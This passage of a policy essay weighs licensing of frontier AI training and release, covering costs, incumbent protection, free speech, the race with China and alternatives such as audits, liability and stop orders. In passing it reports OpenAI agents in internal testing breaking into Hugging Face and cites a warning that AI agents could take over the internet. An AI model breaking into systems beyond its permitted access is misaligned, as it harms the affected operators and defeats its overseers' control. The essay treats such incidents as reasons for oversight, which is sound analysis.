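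Belfield expects a licensing authority to deal with only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He notes that goods on the international nuclear control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. He also thinks the burden would be light, since developers already assess risks when they plan a training run and would only have to share the results. His estimate of the number of companies was reasonable for the frontier in 2024, but forecasts of many more large models make it less certain that there will be so few applicants.

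Finally, supporters point to industries that already need government permission. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) reports that around June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation like that of cars, aeroplanes and drugs, modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Of these, only aeroplanes and drugs are precedents for a licence. The FAA approves an aircraft design before airlines can use it, and the Food and Drug Administration approves a new medicine before anyone can sell it. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, though the regulator can order a recall later.

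### How far the medicines precedent goes

Drug companies are free to experiment but must prove a product safe before selling it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) suggests treating AI the same way, with unrestricted development and thorough checks before release.

The American drug system is stricter than that. Before a company first tests a new drug on people, it must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and wait 30 days. The trial can then begin unless the agency puts it on hold. Trials usually grow from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients before the company applies for approval to sell the drug. An AI law could copy the first step by letting a developer file its plan and start training after 30 days unless the authority objected. This would be lighter than a full licence because the developer wouldn't need explicit approval.

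The comparison with drugs is weaker for testing. A drug trial measures whether a given dose helps patients with a given disease more than it harms them. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. The results apply to later patients because they resemble the patients in the trial. People who test a model's safeguards resemble future attackers less closely, since attackers choose their own methods and share whatever works. Long testing before release did not prevent the June order against Fable 5.

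Drug approval is a good precedent for licensing a model's release but a poor one for licensing its training. An unapproved drug in a laboratory freezer cannot hurt anyone outside, but a model can do harm before it is released. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing. A permit to build a nuclear reactor is closer to a training licence, because officials decide before the reactor exists. But engineers can use well-tested physics to calculate how a reactor design will behave, and nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for a model's dangerous abilities.

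### What a $10 million licence would cost

If a licence costs a developer $10 million in fees, staff, tests and legal advice (an assumption, not an official estimate), it adds 7 per cent to the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run, which is about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. For a developer like Anthropic, whose training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, the better comparison is with research and development (R&D) compute of about $12 billion a year. One licence is less than 0.1 per cent of that, and even four a year would be only a third of 1 per cent.

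A new entrant would also have research costs. If its final run used between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent of its R&D compute, as at the three companies that Epoch AI studied, a $140 million run would imply a research budget of $620 million to $1.46 billion. The licence would cost between 0.7 and 1.6 per cent of that budget, or roughly 8 to 19 times the large developer's share. An entrant that mostly copied known methods would spend less on research, so the licence would cost closer to 7 per cent of its budget.

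| | Large developer | New entrant |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute in a year | About $12 billion | $0.6 to $1.5 billion |
| $10 million licence as a share of one run | 7% | 7% |
| $10 million licence as a share of R&D compute | 0.08% | 0.7 to 1.6% |
| Cost of a 30-day wait with the chips already rented | Small, if other work can use the chips | Up to $47 million |
| Cost of a refusal with the chips already rented | Small, if other work can use the chips | Up to $140 million |

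Waiting for a licence could cost the entrant much more than applying for one. If its 32,500 chips sat idle for 30 days, the delay and the licence together would cost $57 million, or 41 per cent of the price of the training run. A 10 per cent chance of refusal would add an expected loss of $14 million if the entrant could not use or re-let its chips. A large developer could use its idle chips for experiments or rent them to customers. A firm deadline, and a decision before the developer has to commit to the chips, would therefore help entrants more than a lower fee.

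The burden would also grow if the authority lowered the threshold to keep up with better training methods. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, and the threshold fell with it, a $10 million licence would add 64 per cent to the cost of a run at the threshold after two years. After four years, the licence would cost almost six times as much as the run. To keep regulating a capability once small developers could reach it, the authority would need a far cheaper procedure for them, and it would have many more developers to examine.

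### Protection for incumbents

These costs give some support to the most common objection to licensing, that it protects the leading companies. The opinion newsletter Amuse on X raises this objection in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, which opposes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed inspectors. It cites a report that OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the bill, and questions whether a new laboratory could understand, budget for and meet its duties before running out of money. If only a few inspectors qualified and each had a long waiting list, the shortage could have the same effect on a developer as a ban.

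The newsletter concedes that the bill's sponsors saw the problem. The bill would require a licensed inspector only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, and it would have a congressional watchdog study the inspection market every year. A training licence could exempt smaller companies in the same way, but it would then miss a small developer with an unusually dangerous model.

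The behaviour of the leading companies is mixed evidence on whether licensing would shut out their competitors. If they thought it would, with little burden on themselves, they would probably lobby for it. Sam Altman proposed a licence in 2023, but by October 2026 he was asking for a "lighter touch regulatory stance", according to the Los Angeles Times. Anthropic's draft bill has no training licence either. Perhaps the companies expect a licence to restrict them more than it would help them. The newspaper's columnist gives the less flattering explanation that AI companies welcome regulation as long as they have designed it.

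Licensing could also weaken incumbents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework under which every AI company would need a public charter, renewable every ten years. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would charter the rest. A company could own AI systems or AI infrastructure, but not both. This would break up some of the biggest companies, so whether a licence protects incumbents depends a lot on its conditions. The $1 billion threshold would still apply to many start-ups, since investors often value AI companies at that much before they have trained a frontier model.

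### Open-weight developers and universities

IBM and Meta told New York legislators that the state's frontier AI bill would put an unworkable burden on small developers, PYMNTS reports. Assemblyman Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, replied that it would apply only to companies spending at least $100 million to train a model. The same argument applies to a training licence that starts at 10^26 FLOP. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were trained with far less compute than that. Apertus-70B, which Swiss public universities helped to build, used less than a tenth of the threshold, assuming 40 per cent hardware utilisation.

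The reply fails at the much lower limits in some international proposals. Monitoring runs from 10^22 FLOP or banning them above 10^24 FLOP would affect universities and those open-weight developers. The reply also fails for a licence to release a model, which a cautious authority would refuse more often for open weights than for paid access. Such refusals would hurt even universities that never train large models, because researchers need the weights to study how a model works.

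Supporters of licensing can answer that the case for checking a model before release is clearest when the release is open, because nobody can recall the model afterward. That argument holds for a model with proven dangerous abilities, but it doesn't justify refusing an open release based on training compute alone, since compute is only a rough guide to danger.

### Loss of ground to China

In testimony published by the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer warned the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that a patchwork of state rules would hurt the United States in an "AI Cold War" with China and other adversaries. David Sacks made a similar argument when he was the White House's AI adviser, citing 1,200 state bills. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* replies that few bills become law. It reports that states enacted 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025, but only 33 regulated how private businesses develop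 or use AI.

Both men were arguing against state rules, and a single federal licence would not create a patchwork. Delay is the harder problem. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by about 14 per cent in 30 days, so a month's wait would set a developer back slightly. Repeated waits would add up only if developers could not apply while preparing the next run. Anthropic's own postponement of at least six weeks suggests that a leading developer can tolerate a delay of that length, though a company may plan better around a delay it has chosen.

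A licence could also protect the American lead if it required good security, because a thief who copied a model's weights would gain the results of a training run without needing the chips. Belfield cites a five-level scale of security for model weights from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or its own employees from stealing a model.

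A government mainly worried about Chinese competition could probably do more by refusing to sell chips to China than by sparing its own developers a month's wait for review. Records released in November showed that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then, according to Lau and colleagues. If each chip matched an H200, together they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days at 40 per cent utilisation. Amodei supports both slower frontier development and tighter limits on chips for China.

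### Whether officials could judge an application

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, makes the most detailed complaint about officials' lack of expertise. He argues in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 post on Hyperdimensional, that the executive order of that month had created a licensing system in practice, although the testing was supposed to be voluntary. He writes that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. He knew of nobody in the administration with experience at a frontier developer. Officials had hired someone with such experience to run the Commerce Department's AI testing centre but dismissed him within days. The centre's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis.

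Ball was too pessimistic in predicting that, without a safety standard, the government would refuse every request for a general release. Fable 5 returned after 19 days, and De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the limited rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 lasted two weeks. But the government approved these releases without publishing its criteria, so the approvals do not show that officials had a reliable way to judge the models.

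A licensing authority could charge fees to pay for better staff. It could also rely on private inspectors, as the FRONTIER Act would, but someone in government would still need to judge whether those inspectors are competent. This is hard even for an experienced regulator. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. An AI authority would also be tempted to rely on the applicant's knowledge, and it would have far less history to learn from.

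### Power over a general-purpose technology

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball also objects to a licence on principle, even if the officials were competent. He argues that general-purpose AI creates too many kinds of risk for one licensing body to understand, and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on that body. He considers an FDA-style licence too great a concentration of power over such a fundamental technology. He also rejects leaving AI alone, and wants private organisations to do much of the work of verifying developers' safety claims.

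Once a company needs permission to exist, legislators can attach almost any condition to that permission. The charters in Jayapal's framework, for example, would require union and public-interest representatives on company boards, and would keep AI companies out of search, social media, banking and retail. Few of these conditions have much to do with whether a model is dangerous.

Recent events make the fear of political misuse reasonable. The Straits Times reports that the administration barred Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and restricted its best models in June. No public evidence connects the two decisions, but a company in that position could hardly be sure that officials would judge its next application only on safety. Companies can also put pressure on officials. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed,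 an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but she wants the process to have published thresholds, fixed deadlines, understandable results and somebody to hold accountable. Export rules have long specified the encryption strength or processor speed that brings a product under control, while the government has kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could similarly publish a compute or capability threshold for AI and keep their tests classified. Developers would then know when they need permission, but not how to get it. A licensing system would also need to give written reasons for refusals and allow quick appeals.

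### Constitutional limits

Requiring a licence to publish software may count as a restriction on speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because the US government required an export licence before he could publish encryption code. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999, holding that the rules were a prior restraint (a requirement for official permission before speaking) and gave officials too much discretion without adequate review by judges. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, though judges may consider what the code does.

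The free-speech objection is much stronger against some licences than others. Publishing a model's weights is the activity most like publishing code, although weights are billions of numbers that people cannot read as they read source code. Selling access to a model is further from speech, though the model's answers are made of words. Running 32,500 chips for three months looks like industrial activity, so a training licence is probably the easiest to defend. American courts have not settled how the objection applies to AI models.

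If judges treated a release licence as a restraint on speech, supporters could lose the feature they value most, the requirement that developers prove their models safe. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said a state that licensed films had to decide quickly, give prompt access to a court and carry the burden of proof. Under the same rule, an AI authority would have to show that a model was dangerous to block its release. The licence would work much like the stop orders in the FRONTIER Act.

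State licences face another limit, because the Constitution restricts how far a state can burden trade between states. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Frazier calls it a "false impression" that unclear court rulings have relaxed this restriction. A federal licence would avoid the problem, but it would still need a clear statute, because in 2024 federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws.

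### Four alternatives to a licence

**Transparency with audits.** California, New York and Illinois have chosen to make developers publish what they do about risk, and Illinois will add yearly audits. *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS also sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. A licensing authority could also adapt by changing its conditions for each new model, but that would require the discretion that Ball and De Mooy distrust.

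Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* describes a dilemma in which governments that act early may lock in bad policies and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Transparency produces evidence in the meantime, but it cannot stop a model that the evidence shows to be dangerous. According to the Carnegie report, California's law is unlikely to be the final policy.

Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause but lets them choose their own precautions without official approval. It works badly when the harm could exceed what the company owns. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and could remove that risk for $100 million. Removing it would prevent an expected $1 billion in damage. But the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million, and it has no financial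 reason to spend the $100 million. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap if any insurer would cover so large a loss.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the state bills that followed California's vetoed SB 1047 dropped its developer liability provisions, which had been among its most controversial. Ordinary negligence law still applies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts could treat a model's training compute as evidence of whether its developer should have foreseen the harm. This would require developers to keep accurate compute records, but not to publish them.

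A law can require stronger precautions once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, but testing can't begin until the model is at least partly trained. The authority can use training compute to decide which models to test first.

Stop orders like those in the FRONTIER Act would burden developers of harmless models less than a licence would, and officials would not have to judge models that do not yet exist. But the government has to notice the danger in time, so it needs prompt notice that a large training run is under way. An exact operation count would rarely change its decision about whether to issue an order.

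| Policy | When it takes effect | What it needs from compute disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Training licence | Before training | Planned total, counting method and inputs, then checks during the run |
| Transparency with audits | Mostly at release, then yearly | Proof of who is above the threshold; exact total for the authority, rounded total for the public |
| Liability | After harm | Records that a court can order the developer to produce |
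| Capability-based duties | After tests on a partly or fully trained model | A rough total, to choose which models to test |
| Stop orders | When officials find serious danger | Early notice of large runs |

Some critics would regulate how people use models instead of the models themselves. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, also published by the American Enterprise Institute, argues that managing risks in the industries that apply AI is just as important as managing the risks of frontier models. Rules on use need no compute figures, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that they can be as onerous as rules for models, and are often more so. A hospital regulator also cannot restrain a criminal who uses a model to break into the hospital's computers.

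### Where the parties stand in late 2026

On 30 November, Amodei published five principles for legislation. Developers would assess risks before training a frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Government or approved outside testers would examine the models, and independent evaluators would have access similar to employees'. Officials could halt training or release if the risk was unacceptable, or if a model's safeguards did not match its abilities. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.

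These principles would not amount to a training licence, because a developer could begin training without permission. The waiting period is closer to a licence, since Amodei would let the responsible agency extend it. If the agency could keep extending it, developers would in effect need its approval to use their best models in research. Amodei opposes a complete pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar wants to go much further and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

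OpenAI published a "blueprint for democratic governance" in June. Altman's later comments were less supportive of regulation, and he told Politico in October that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors present it as a narrow measure. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican, said it "recognizes that not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models because he thinks private audits are not enough. In November, two Democrats and a Republican published another outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,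 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, but this does not show that they want licensing.

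President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". His December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). In September 2026 he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits, which has no penalties and no supervising agency (National Law Review, *Trump's AI Accord*). The controls the administration publicly supports are therefore much lighter than the power it used against Fable 5.

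Some opponents of licensing welcomed the accord. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises it for letting developers choose their own auditors, who need no government licence, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking its public promises. It also criticises the accord for not explaining when the government may intervene. Developers that pick and pay their own auditors have an incentive to choose lenient ones, so this arrangement depends heavily on the threat of punishment.

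### What divides the two sides

Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of how bad the harm could be and how soon. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, and in September he warned that a group of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. In November the law firm Baker Botts observed in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the incidents disclosed by leading laboratories had not yet caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Both could be right, because a few years without such harm is weak evidence about future models.

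A simple calculation shows why these estimates matter. Suppose licensing costs developers a total of $1 billion a year and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 billion in damage. Licensing then pays for itself if the yearly chance of the catastrophe without it is above 2 per cent. For a trillion-dollar catastrophe, the threshold is 0.2 per cent. If licensing reduced the chance by a tenth instead of a half, both thresholds would be five times as high. The calculation leaves out deaths, which would strengthen the case for licensing, and the benefits people lose when useful models are delayed, which would weaken it.

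That reduction depends partly on whether compute remains a reliable sign of which models are dangerous. Belfield assumes that it will, while critics of compute thresholds think better methods are already making it less reliable. A supporter who agreed with the critics could still favour licensing, but would have to base it on a company's research spending or a model's abilities.

The sides also disagree about whether officials could tell from a training plan that a model would be dangerous. A government could test this without refusing anyone a licence. It could require developers to file plans for large runs in confidence, have its own experts predict each model's abilities, and compare the predictions with tests of the finished models. If the experts regularly missed dangerous abilities or predicted ones that never appeared, a licensing authority would have little basis for deciding which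 runs to refuse.
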